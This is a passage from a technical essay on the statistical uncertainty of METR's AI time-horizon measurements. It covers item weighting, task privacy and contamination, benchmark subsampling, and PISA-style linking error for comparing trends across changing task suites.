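independent items. For nine crosswords with a correlation of 0.25 that is three, the same total weight that METR's $1/\sqrt{n}$ weighting gives them. For four items the weighting matches a correlation of 0.33, and for twenty a correlation of 0.18.

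The increase in error therefore depends on whether an analyst removes whole families or some items from each. METR's current suite has 228 items in 79 families. A similar suite of 80 families, with three items each and a correlation of 0.5 within families, would be equivalent to 120 independent items. Keeping one item from every family would leave 80 independent items and increase the error by 22%. Removing two thirds of the families would also leave 80 items but increase the error by 73%, as the square-root rule predicts.

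Repeated runs of a model on one item are even more alike. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a model on an item had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent, with success rates given by the fitted curves. Whether a model can do an item therefore depends on more than the item's human time and the model's general ability, and these other factors stay largely the same from run to run. Nguyen and Fithian's own statistical model includes a correlation between runs, which reduces the influence of items that an AI model attempted many times.

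Suppose a model passes half of all items. On 17% of the items, each run has a 50% chance of passing, and on the rest the outcome never changes. Then $v_{\text{run}}$ is 0.17 × 0.25, or about 0.04, and $v_{\text{item}}$ is about 0.21. Going from one run per item to eight lowers the standard error of the success rate by 8%, and unlimited further runs would lower it by another 1%. Using eight times as many items, with one run each, would lower it by 65%.

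METR's change of evaluation software provides a rough check on how much horizons vary when the items stay the same. METR ran three models on the new suite in both the old and new systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes in one and 57 in the other, o3's was 116 and 119, and GPT-4o's was 6 and 5. The results agreed less closely for five models on the old suite, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 to 164 minutes, and GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old system. These differences reflect both real effects of the software and noise between runs, but they are well inside the published intervals, whose width comes mostly from the items.

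### Which items carry the information

A task that a model is almost certain to pass, or to fail, tells an evaluator little about its ability. Fisher information expresses this as a number. It is the amount that one result contributes to the precision of an estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance. Let $\theta$ be a model's log horizon in doublings, and $P$ its chance of passing an item under METR's logistic curve. If $\theta$ rises slightly, $P$ rises at the rate $\beta P(1-P)$. For a result $x$, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the derivative of the log-likelihood is then $\beta(x-P)$. The information is the variance of this derivative:

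$$I(\theta)=\beta^2P(1-P), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i I_i(\theta)}}$$

The information peaks at $P=1/2$, where the item's human time equals the model's horizon. With $\beta$ at 0.6 per doubling, it falls off on both sides as follows:

| Distance of the item from the horizon | 0 | 1 doubling | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information compared with an item at the horizon | 100% | 92% | 71% | 31% | 10% | 1% |

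A ten-second item is eleven doublings below the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, and all 66 SWAA items together provide less information about that model than one item of about five hours. The SWAA items make up 29% of the suite, but in its March 2026 note METR lists dropping them among the changes that move its current horizons by less than 10%. However, in its note on limitations, METR (2026) describes the error bars without SWAA as "super wide", because the early models then have hardly any items they can pass.

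Removing the easiest or hardest items has a different effect from removing items at random. METR's suite has 31 items of eight hours or more, 14% of the total. Losing 14% of the items at random would increase every model's standard error by about 8%. If the items were instead spread evenly over the logarithm of human time up to 30 hours, removing those above eight hours would raise the standard error for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 5.3 hours, by about 18% and hardly change GPT-4's. The error would grow most at the recent end of the series, where each point has a large influence on the slope.

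The same formula helps to assess a complaint in *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025. The post points out that frontier models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range that contains only 14 items of the original suite. It argues that 14 items are too few to support the conclusions people drew about AI timelines and investment.

If the logistic curve is right, a count of 14 is too low. For a model with a two-hour horizon, half of the information comes from items between about 34 minutes and 7 hours, and the other half from shorter or longer ones. But evaluators can use those more distant items only if they assume the shape of the curve. A commenter on the post estimated each model's success rate from nearby items alone and found somewhat wider intervals and a similar overall trend. The complaint is therefore more serious for a single model's horizon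 than for the long-run slope.

A further test comes from the 34 items, 15% of the suite, whose statements and solutions are public. METR's note of March 2026 refits the horizons without them. A random subset shares its items with the full suite, so the two estimates should typically differ by

$$\sigma_{\text{full}}\sqrt{\frac1f-1}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{full}}$ is the standard error with all items. With 85% of the items kept and a standard error of half a doubling, this is 0.2 doublings, or about 15%. Most horizons changed by 5 to 10%. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is 0.74 doublings. METR attributes this almost entirely to RE-Bench, the machine-learning research items of about eight hours. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its runs, compared with 0 to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. A few items near the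 top of the suite can therefore move the newest point much further than the number of removed items suggests.

### What METR gained by enlarging its suite

METR's update of January 2026 shows what happens when the number of items goes up. If every item counted equally, the square-root rule predicts that going from 170 to 228 items should make intervals 14% narrower. If only the items of eight hours or more mattered, which rose from 14 to 31, intervals should become 33% narrower. Widths have to be compared on a logarithmic scale because the estimates themselves moved:

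| Model | Old interval (minutes) | Width in doublings | New interval (minutes) | Width in doublings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110–1,268 | 3.53 | 170–729 | 2.10 | −40% |
| GPT-5 | 68–281 | 2.05 | 117–480 | 2.04 | −1% |
| o3 | 48–165 | 1.78 | 74–201 | 1.44 | −19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44–144 | 1.71 | 58–170 | 1.55 | −9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28–94 | 1.75 | 32–106 | 1.73 | −1% |
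| GPT-4, November 2023 | 4.0–16.1 | 2.01 | 1.6–7.5 | 2.23 | +11% |
| GPT-4, first version | 2.5–10.3 | 2.04 | 1.6–6.9 | 2.11 | +3% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the long items clearly predict the change in the interval better. The interval narrowed even more than they predict, mainly at the upper end, which had extended into a range with very few items. Tasks that the two GPT-4 versions had almost no chance of passing did not make their estimates more precise. The result for GPT-5 fits neither prediction, because its interval stayed the same width even though it was the second strongest of these models. METR also removed or revised some of the old items, which could also have affected the intervals.

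The estimate of the trend since 2023 did not become more precise. The interval for the doubling time narrowed from 129–211 days to 107–161 days, but only because the estimated growth is faster. In doublings a year, the interval went from 1.73–2.83 to 2.27–3.41, so its width increased slightly, from 1.10 to 1.14.

One reason is that METR re-estimated fewer models. Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max set records on the old suite but have no new estimates, which leaves eleven record-setting models instead of fourteen. The sum of squared deviations from the mean date falls from 8.0 to 6.0 squared years, which alone increases the slope's standard error by 16% if the errors are independent. The new items also did not help at the early end of the trend, where GPT-4 has high leverage.

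These two reasons account for the result fairly well. Repeating the calculation for separate redraws with the new intervals and eleven models gives a width of 0.85 doublings a year, compared with 0.81 before, a small increase like the one in METR's own figures. With new estimates for all fourteen models, the width would have been about 0.73. METR's additional items therefore probably made the slope more precise, but the missing models offset the gain.

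### The ceiling of the suite

By 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure. No item takes people longer than 30 hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It is the last model on the plot that Nguyen and Fithian reproduce.

When a model's horizon is in the middle of the range, the test includes easier items that the model mostly passes and harder ones that it mostly fails. When the horizon is at the upper limit, only the easier items remain. If the items are evenly spread, this halves the information and makes the standard error $\sqrt2$ times as large. When the horizon is two doublings beyond the limit, only 23% of the information is left, and the standard error is about twice as large as in the middle.

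This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the steepness of the curve as known. Without harder items, a shallow curve with a long horizon and a steep curve with a shorter one can fit the same results almost equally well. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this change could only improve the model's results, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

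Other choices of curve lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had made all curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. When METR compared a range of fitting methods, a logistic curve with one steepness for all models best predicted results on left-out task families. A shared steepness is sensible when informative items are scarce because it leaves fewer quantities to estimate from each model's results.

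Under these conditions, removing the hardest items reduces precision and also lowers the test's ceiling. A point estimate can then become only a lower limit on capability, and the best models seem to level off even if their capabilities continue to grow.

### Studies of deliberately reduced benchmarks

Some researchers carefully choose small subsets of questions to stand in for a full benchmark. tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo et al., 2024) does this using item response theory. It groups questions by how models answered them in the past and keeps one representative from each group.

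Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested this method, three other ways of choosing items, and random sampling. They used existing results from 366 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 470 models on three other benchmarks. In each of 50 trials, they selected subsets using one group of models and tested those subsets on other models. They measured how far apart two models' accuracies on the full benchmark must be for the subset to rank them in the same order at least 80% of the time.

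With ten items, no method could do this for models less than 3 percentage points apart on MMLU or 6.5 points apart on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, random sampling needed a gap of 20 points and tinyBenchmarks needed 12.5. At about 250 items, random sampling did about as well as the careful methods, and all methods needed a gap of 2 points or less.

These gaps also show how much it helps to compare models on the same items. If two models with success rates near 50% each answered their own random 250 items, the standard error of the difference would be 4.5 points, and the gap would have to be 3.8 points for an 80% chance of ranking them correctly. We would expect the observed gap of 2 points or less if the two models' results on the same items had a correlation of at least 0.7.

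For tinyBenchmarks on BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the required gap fell from 16 points with 10 items to 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. Under the square-root rule, it would have fallen from 16 to 5.1 and 1.6. The gap fell faster partly because the subsets overlap with the questions used to define the correct ranking. The study drew subsets from half of each benchmark, here about 2,880 questions, so a subset of 1,000 contains about a third of the questions behind that ranking. This overlap makes it easier for a subset to agree with the full benchmark than to measure the underlying ability accurately.

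Progress trends often depend on comparing models with similar scores, which small subsets of test items are worst at ranking. Among 32 models of about the same size, 51% of pairs differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Yauney and colleagues conclude that a subset of 25 items is unlikely to preserve the ranking within those pairs.

In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (August 2026), El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues examined how much results depend on which questions are kept. They ran three models on two tests of social bias with about 2,000 questions each, then drew five subsets containing half the questions and five containing about an eighth. For accuracy and two measures of the models' reasoning, results varied more between the small subsets than between the large ones in all 18 comparisons. For one model on the image-based test, the standard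 deviation of accuracy rose from 0.82 points across the large subsets to 2.91 across the small ones.

The spread between such subsets can also fail to show an error they share. On the text-based test, Google's Gemma-4-12B scored 91.8% on all questions but averaged 94.1% on the five small subsets. Its scores on those subsets differed by only about 0.4 points, yet all were about two points too high. El Kady and colleagues caution that the subsets overlap, so their spread is not a confidence interval.

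### Intervals for very small counts

With very few items, the usual formula for a confidence interval fails as well. If a model passes ten out of ten, the standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ is zero, so the model appears to have a success rate of exactly 100%. An exact binomial interval for the same result runs from 69% to 100%. With ten independent items and a true success rate of 90%, the usual "95%" interval contains the true value only 65% of the time.

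*How to game the METR plot* reports that, in METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six items between two and four hours, although it did well on items of one to two hours. The author suspects this is because most of the six were cybersecurity contests, an area in which AI developers were cautious at the time. But for zero successes in six independent items, an exact interval for the success rate extends up to 46%. The fitted curve gives the model about a 28% chance on a task of just under three hours, so it would fail all six about 14% of the time by chance alone, and more often if the items are related.

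High reliability is particularly hard to establish. METR estimates that a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. This matches a simple calculation, in which a model that fails 1% of tasks has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent ones in a row. Even with enough tasks, if 2% of them are broken, a perfect model scores 98%, and METR's method would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

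## A worked case: METR's trend refitted on 32 private tasks

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, May 2025) checked whether METR's trend depended on tasks that AI models could have seen in training. It reproduced METR's result, then repeated the fit using only fully private HCAST tasks. This moved the date at which the trend line reached month-long tasks from before 2030 to mid-2039.

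Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) published the original fit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's paper. The fit covered eleven frontier models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave a doubling time of 212 days with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. The 80% interval for reaching a horizon of one working month ran from late 2028 to early 2031.

HCAST labels each task by how much of it is public:

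| Label | Meaning | Tasks in METR's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private | Only METR has seen and used the task | 32 |
| Public problem | The task is online, but the solution is not | 22 |
| Public solution | The task and its solution are both online | 17 |
| Easy to memorise | The solution is public and looks easy for a model to memorise | 18 |

Two more tasks count as semi-private. abstractapplic kept only the 32, and also left out the SWAA and RE-Bench tasks because it was unclear how private they were. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 solved none of the remaining tasks, so they had no measurable horizon and dropped out of the fit. An attempt to keep them in produced many warnings and gave a date of mid-2024, which had already passed. With only the models since GPT-4o, the date was mid-2032. abstractapplic left open whether these later dates reflected reality or just the small sample.

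### The replies

Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, replied under abstractapplic's post that the refit "basically throws away all the statistical power of the paper". The suite was already small because it was expensive, with the human timings alone costing more than $150,000. Keeping only 32 of its 170 tasks should widen the error bars by a factor of $\sqrt{170/32}$, or 2.3. The private tasks are also all too hard for models before GPT-4, so the fit covers only two of the original six years. This makes the error bars on the slope another three times wider, for a combined factor of 6.9.

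Kwa also ran the refit three ways. With the private tasks and the SWAA tasks, the doubling time was about 8 months, close to the original 7 but with large error bars. Adding RE-Bench gave a date for the one-month horizon similar to the paper's, but with much more uncertainty. Without SWAA and RE-Bench, METR's program stopped with an error because the slope was sometimes negative. When Kwa suppressed the errors and fitted the trend for 2024 and 2025, the 80% interval for the one-month horizon ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. He called this consistent with the main result but "pretty uninformative".

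Among private tasks that take people less than an hour, he also found it hard to tell whether longer tasks were harder for AI at all. Without that relationship, a time horizon has little meaning. The small sample may not fully explain this, since Nguyen and Fithian found a similar flat stretch in the full suite.

Megan Kinniment, another of the paper's authors, found the mid-2039 date surprising because none of METR's own robustness checks had moved the result nearly as far. If the trend really were that sensitive to task privacy, she thought, METR would have to rethink its tasks and analysis, but she suspected the filter was responsible. It had removed all the tasks under one minute, and with them the three oldest models, leaving a short series that was very sensitive to noise. METR staff had written the SWAA tasks for the paper and never published them, so they should have counted as fully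 private under HCAST's own labels.

abstractapplic agreed with the diagnosis, restored the SWAA tasks and the three models, and changed the dates to mid-2030 for all models and mid-2029 for those since GPT-4o. Compared with the fit to all tasks, these dates were later by half a year and two years.

Kinniment's question about the target date also showed that the first refit had defined a month as 730 hours of clock time, whereas METR uses 167 working hours. The contributor expected this to matter little, since the two are only 2.1 doublings apart, which takes 1.2 years at METR's pace. But a line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes to 730 hours in mid-2039 rises by only 0.66 doublings a year, so the same gap takes 3.2 years. The different definition therefore probably accounts for about three of the nine years between the two dates.

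Another reader, JustisMills, trusted the metric less after seeing how many judgement calls it involved, and in any other field would have waited for more studies. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was very slightly reassured that restricting the fit to private tasks delayed the date by a few years.

### Is 6.9 the right factor?

The published release dates and success rates let us check Kwa's estimate. The recalculation here does not come from METR or the discussion.

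The factor of 3 is only the ratio of the two periods' lengths. The standard error of the slope depends on the date spread, which is 40.1 squared years for the eleven models. It is only 2.8 for the eight models from GPT-4 onwards, because there are fewer of them and six came out within ten months. The square root of the ratio of the two spreads is 3.75, so dropping the older models reduces precision more than Kwa assumed.

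The factor of 2.3 is too high because it includes the loss of the 66 SWAA tasks, and GPT-4 and its successors pass 97 to 100% of these. A task that a model passes 98% of the time provides about 8% as much information as one it passes half the time. All 66 together therefore provide about as much information about the first GPT-4 as five tasks it passes half the time, and less about most later models. Comparing the 104 longer tasks with the 32 that remained is fairer and gives a factor of 1.8.

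| | Kwa's comparison | Factor | Recalculated comparison | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 to 32 | 2.3 | 104 to 32 | 1.8 |
| Dates | 6 years to 2 years | 3 | date spread of 40.1 to 2.8 | 3.75 |
| Product | | 6.9 | | 6.8 |

The two corrections almost cancel, so Kwa's total is nearly right although both of its parts are off.

Multiplying the factors assumes that all of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, but some of it is real scatter around the trend. If the scatter is 0.50 doublings and the item error is 0.25, as assumed earlier, removing tasks increases the total deviation by a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.8, and the product falls to 4.5.

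METR's bootstrap interval does not include this scatter, so the factor of 1.8 applies to it in full. But the models share tasks, so much of their item error cancels. When METR moved the start of its trend from 2019 to 2023, the interval became 1.8 times as wide, less than the 2.7 times expected from the dates alone. If the factor of 3.75 shrinks in the same proportion, it becomes 2.5, and multiplying it by the earlier factor of 1.8 again gives about 4.5.

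However, the true factor could well be above 4.5, because the privacy filter did not remove tasks at random. It left few tasks easy enough for GPT-4, so GPT-4's horizon is probably one of the worst measured. That horizon also has the most influence on the fit, with a leverage of 0.66, the highest of the eight models.

The paper estimates 1.72 doublings a year, with an interval from 1.47 to 2.13. Widening each side of the interval by a factor of 4.5 gives 0.57 to 3.6, and a factor of 6.9 gives −0.04 to 4.6. Both ranges include the 0.66 implied by mid-2039. The first refit was therefore too imprecise to contradict the published trend with either factor, so Kwa's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact one.

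His interval from 2026 to 2047 comes from the trend for 2024 and 2025 alone, for which the paper had six frontier models, so it does not directly measure that imprecision. The date spread of those six models is 0.42 squared years, which makes the factor for the dates 9.7 instead of 3.75. A fit from GPT-4 onwards would have given a narrower interval.

### How METR came to write the short tasks

METR had faced the same shortage of old models in its early fits. Under the post, Kinniment described a very early graph made with HCAST alone, from models released within six months of each other. Extending its line by 12 months gave a 95% interval for the horizon of 30 minutes to 2 years, or 13 doublings at 2,000 working hours a year. The later exploratory fit was only a little better. It covered five doublings of the horizon, and its doubling time was six months or three depending on which models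 were included.

METR then wrote the SWAA tasks to include the three oldest models in the trend. Three of the five task families involve a common decision, such as which file most likely contains a password, and the other two cover code completion and arithmetic. Kwa and colleagues wrote all the tasks before seeing any AI attempts and developed the prompt on a separate set of tasks, so they could not choose tasks that put the old models on the expected trend line.

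METR then compared the long trend with a fit that did not use the new tasks. Models from 2023 to 2025, tested only on HCAST and RE-Bench, gave a doubling time of 191 days, compared with 212 for the full six years, which makes recent growth 11% faster. The first version of the paper concluded that the recent trend "retrodicts the longer-term trend well". The revised version, which includes o3, gives 172 days compared with 207, or 20% faster growth. It concludes that recent growth may be faster, though the difference is still within the margin of error.

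The comparison is reassuring but not very sensitive. The scatter of the points suggests that chance alone could easily make the slopes of the short and long fits differ by half a doubling a year. The two fits also share most of their models, so they are not independent.

The long trend therefore depends on the SWAA tasks giving roughly correct horizons for the oldest models. Kwa conceded that the tasks have problems, including that Claude wrote many of them, but thought it unlikely that another benchmark would give GPT-2 and GPT-3 horizons ten times longer or shorter. If both horizons were really ten times as long, the doubling time would rise from about 207 to 309 days, so his argument depends on the error being smaller than that.

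### What the private tasks leave open

The replies explain why the private tasks at first gave such a different date. They do not show that the full set of tasks is unbiased, because a noisy result from clean tasks is compatible with either a small or a large bias.

As abstractapplic pointed out, a later model's training data can only contain more of the benchmark than an earlier model's. Leaks therefore raise recent horizons more than old ones, which makes the trend steeper. This error does not cancel out of the slope, as one shared by all models would. Some of the tasks date from around the time of GPT-4o, when growth seems to speed up. The contributor's own task, for example, dates from April 2024, so earlier models cannot have trained on it.

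Suppose that leaks had doubled the horizons of the six models from 2024 and 2025 and left the older ones unchanged. The six-year slope would then be too high by 0.20 doublings a year, and the doubling time without the leaks would have been 240 days instead of 212. Kwa's refit on private and SWAA tasks gave nearly the same figure, about 8 months. The change from 7 months to 8 is in the direction that leaks would produce, but chance differences of this size are also common with so few tasks. In a fit that starts with GPT-4, the same leaks would raise the slope by 0.64 doublings a year, so they would undermine claims about recent acceleration more than claims about the long-run trend.

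METR can't be certain that a task it labels private is still private. A contributor could reuse the idea elsewhere, or someone else could invent a nearly identical task, and METR would have no way to find out. Running a model on a private task also sends the task to whoever hosts the model. For open-source models, METR accepts only hosts that offer the option of keeping no data.

Some biases would affect private and public tasks alike. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the topics of HCAST's tasks are public, and argues that a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests. This could happen without any task leaking, and a fit to private tasks would not reveal it.

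### Bias against variance

An analyst who removes suspect tasks accepts more random error in exchange for less bias. The usual way to compare the two is the root mean squared error, which is the typical total error of an estimate:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

The interval in the first version of METR's paper corresponds to a standard error of 0.17 doublings a year. With private and SWAA tasks, it would be at most 1.8 times as large, or 0.31, since the old models stay in the fit. With private tasks alone, the factor of 4.5 gives 0.77. If the private and SWAA tasks are free of bias, the total errors in doublings a year are:

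| Effect of leaks on horizons from 2024 and 2025 | Bias with all tasks | Total error, all tasks | Total error, private and SWAA tasks | Total error, private tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| doubled | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| quadrupled | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The full set is the better choice until leaks have inflated recent horizons about 2.4 times, so it is still better when they have doubled but not when they have quadrupled. Private tasks alone, which leave out the SWAA tasks as well, are the worst choice in every row and would beat the full set only if leaks had inflated recent horizons more than about thirteenfold.

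METR's published 95% interval does not account for bias from leaked tasks. If leaks had doubled the recent horizons, the interval would contain the true slope only about 78% of the time, and if leaks had quadrupled them, about a third of the time. The interval from the private and SWAA tasks would be wider but would keep its stated coverage. An analyst who needs a trustworthy range might therefore prefer the smaller set even when its estimate is less accurate on average.

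Of the 104 longer tasks, 35 have public solutions. Suppose these 35 are spread evenly over all task lengths, and a model passes any it has memorised, regardless of length. With METR's typical curve, each of the six newest models would need to have memorised about 28 of the 35 to reach the break-even point, where their measured horizons are 2.4 times too long. If each had memorised half of them, the horizons would be about 1.6 times too long.

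Memorisation on that scale seems unlikely because most horizons hardly changed when METR refitted them without the public tasks in March 2026. METR traced the one large drop to RE-Bench. This refit is a better test for leaks than the one from May 2025 because it removed only 15% of the tasks, so the horizons stayed precise enough to show a large bias.

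## When the items change between measurements

Evaluators replace tasks as well as removing them, because old tasks become too easy for newer models. A long trend therefore combines results from different tests. School testing faced this problem first. PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, has tested 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science since 2000. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs it and adds new questions over time. It repeats some questions in two or more rounds and uses these common items to tell whether pupils have improved or the test has become easier. A different set of common items would have given a somewhat different trend.

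OECD therefore sets conditions for comparing two rounds. The rounds must share enough items, those items must keep their measurement properties, and they must adequately cover all parts of the subject.

### Linking error

Suppose two rounds share $k$ items, and average ability really changes by $\Delta$ between them. Each item also becomes easier or harder for reasons of its own. Schools may have stopped teaching a topic, for instance, or the item may now come later in the test. Let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which item $i$ became easier beyond what the change in ability explains. Judged by that item alone, ability has changed by $\Delta+\delta_i$. The link between the rounds averages over all common items:

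$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \delta_i$$

If the common items are a random draw from a large pool in which the shifts average zero, the error in $\hat\Delta$ has a standard deviation of

$$\mathrm{LE} = \frac{s_\delta}{\sqrt k}, \qquad s_\delta^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2$$

In its simplest form, the linking error is the standard deviation of the items' difficulty shifts divided by the square root of the number of items. The formula does not include the number of pupils, because testing more pupils gives a better estimate of each item's shift but does not remove the shifts.

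To see the effect, suppose the shifts have a standard deviation of 20 PISA points. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, this is about what pupils of around 15 gain in a year of schooling. Suppose also that a country's average has a standard error of 2 points in each round from the sampling of pupils:

| Pupils | Common items | Error from pupils | Linking error | Total | Smallest significant change |
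|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as now | 40 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| four times as many | 40 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| unlimited | 40 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| as now | 160 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

Quadrupling the number of items reduces uncertainty slightly more here than quadrupling the number of pupils. Even with an unlimited number of pupils, changes of 6 points would remain in doubt.

In AI evaluation, repeated runs of a model correspond to the additional pupils. Suppose developers train their newer models heavily on programming. Those models then improve faster on programming tasks than on other tasks, so a suite with many programming tasks shows a steeper trend. Running every model a thousand times on each task would measure that trend very precisely, but would not show how much it depends on the choice of tasks.

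### What PISA and NAEP do about it

The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) lists three measurable sources of error: the sampling of pupils, the limited reliability of the test, and the linking of different tests across rounds. The first two are part of the standard error of a country's average in each round. For a change between rounds, the linking error is added as a variance:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{change}) = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2+\mathrm{LE}^2}$$

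The linking error affects all countries in the same way. If the common items happen to become easier, every country seems to improve. The error therefore cancels when analysts compare one country's change with another's, but averaging over many countries does not reduce it.

For example, the average science score across 35 OECD countries fell by 3 points between 2022 and 2025, and the OECD classes this change as not significant. Without the linking error, it would almost certainly have been significant. Even if each country's average had a standard error of 4 points in both rounds, the standard error of the average change would be only $4\sqrt2/\sqrt{35}$, or just under 1 point, which is about a third of the fall. For the change not to be significant, the linking error must be larger than about 1 point.

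An error of a point or two matters because most changes between rounds are small. According to the OECD, until 2018 the average never changed by more than 4 points in mathematics or 5 in reading between consecutive rounds. No plausible linking error could account for the much larger falls since then, which were almost 15 points in mathematics and about 10 in reading between 2018 and 2022, and another 14 in reading after that.

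PISA also looks for items that work differently in some countries. Its software compares each group's pattern of answers with the pattern expected from the item's international difficulty. If the two differ too much, PISA gives the item a separate difficulty for that group, or a shared one for several groups that deviate in the same way. PISA keeps these exceptions to a minimum because each one leaves one fewer item to connect that group to the common scale.

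New items may also measure a different skill from the old ones. When PISA revised its mathematics test for 2022, the OECD fitted a model with one ability for the old items and another for the new. Across groups of pupils defined by country and language, average scores on the two abilities had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99. A model with a single ability achieved 99.8% of the two-ability model's improvement in fit, so the OECD kept one scale. AI evaluators could run the same check whenever they enlarge a suite by estimating each model's capability on the old and new tasks separately.

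The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) found in 1986 that a trend can be misleading even when the questions stay largely the same. Reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds fell implausibly far in two years, after NAEP changed the order of the questions and the timing of the test. In 1988 it gave the old and new versions to comparable random groups of pupils, and the change of format accounted for much of the fall. NAEP used the same design in 2017 when it moved its main tests to tablets, with some pupils still working on paper. METR similarly ran the same tasks in its old and new evaluation software.

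### Leaving out one item at a time

The simple formula needs an estimate of every item's shift, and it treats the shifts as independent. The jackknife avoids the first requirement. An analyst removes one common item, recomputes the whole trend, puts the item back and removes the next. If $\hat\Delta_{(g)}$ is the trend without item or group $g$, and there are $G$ of them, the linking error is

$$\mathrm{LE}_J = \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(\hat\Delta_{(g)}-\bar\Delta\big)^2}$$

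where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean of the recomputed trends. For a simple average of single items, this gives exactly $s_\delta/\sqrt k$. It also works when the trend comes from a more complicated model, such as METR's two-stage fit. Monseur and Berezner proposed replication methods of this kind for international school surveys in 2007.

The assumption of independent shifts often fails in school tests, because several questions may refer to the same text or diagram, forming a group known as a unit. If the subject of the text becomes more familiar, all its questions get easier. Suppose the 40 common items in the example belong to ten units of four, and the shifts within a unit have a correlation of 0.3. The 40 items are then equivalent to only $40/1.9$, or 21, independent ones, and the linking error rises from 3.2 to 4.4 points. A jackknife has to remove a whole unit at a time, rather than single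 items, to capture this increase.

Task families are the units of METR's suite. A jackknife, which leaves out one family at a time, estimates the trend's uncertainty and also shows which family moves the trend most. METR's bootstrap doesn't show this because it redraws all the families at once.

Since 2015, PISA has calculated its linking error by re-estimating the country results of an earlier round with the new round's scaling and measuring how far they differ from the results it first reported. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, compared this with the method in use until 2012, which measured how far the trend depended on the choice of items. They found that the new linking error reflects other kinds of uncertainty and errors in the statistical model, and is not a generalisation of the old one. The two can differ considerably. The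 new linking error is small when two ways of scaling the same common items agree, even if a different set of items would have given a different trend.

The OECD also uses the linking error to allow for changes of method. In 2015, PISA moved mainly to computers, adopted a more flexible scaling model and stopped treating unreached questions at the end of the test as wrong answers. The OECD added the resulting uncertainty to its tests of whether a change is significant, rather than recalculating past results with the new methods.

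### METR's change of suite

School testers cannot give the 2022 test to the 15-year-olds of 2018, who have since grown older, but an AI evaluator such as METR could run a 2023 model on tasks it added in 2026. The old and new task suites then need no items in common, as long as the model is still available, its developer has not changed it, and the new tasks were not in its training data.

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR remeasured 14 models with changed tasks and evaluation software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days (from 2.21 to 2.79 doublings a year), and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days (from 3.35 to 4.12 doublings a year). The models themselves had not changed, so the differences come from the tasks, the evaluation software, chance variation between runs and the choice of which models to include.

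The choice of models hardly mattered for the trend since 2023. A least-squares line through the fourteen record-setting models of the old series reproduces the 165 days. Without the three that METR did not re-estimate, the old horizons give 164 days. The rest of the change comes from new horizons for the eleven other models:

| Change | Effect on the slope (doublings a year) |
|---|---|
| Three models left out | +0.02 |
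| Lower horizons for the two versions of GPT-4 | +0.35 |
| Higher horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.16 |
| New horizons for the five models from 2024 | +0.05 |
| Total | +0.58 |

The two oldest models therefore account for about 60% of the change. METR also attributes the change to lower estimates for old models and higher estimates for recent ones. GPT-5's estimate rose the most among the recent models, by 55%.

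METR thinks most of the revision to individual horizons comes from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs, with a smaller share from the change in software. GPT-4o seems to be an exception. On the old tasks, its horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new software. It was 5 minutes on the new suite, so most of the fall occurred with the tasks unchanged.

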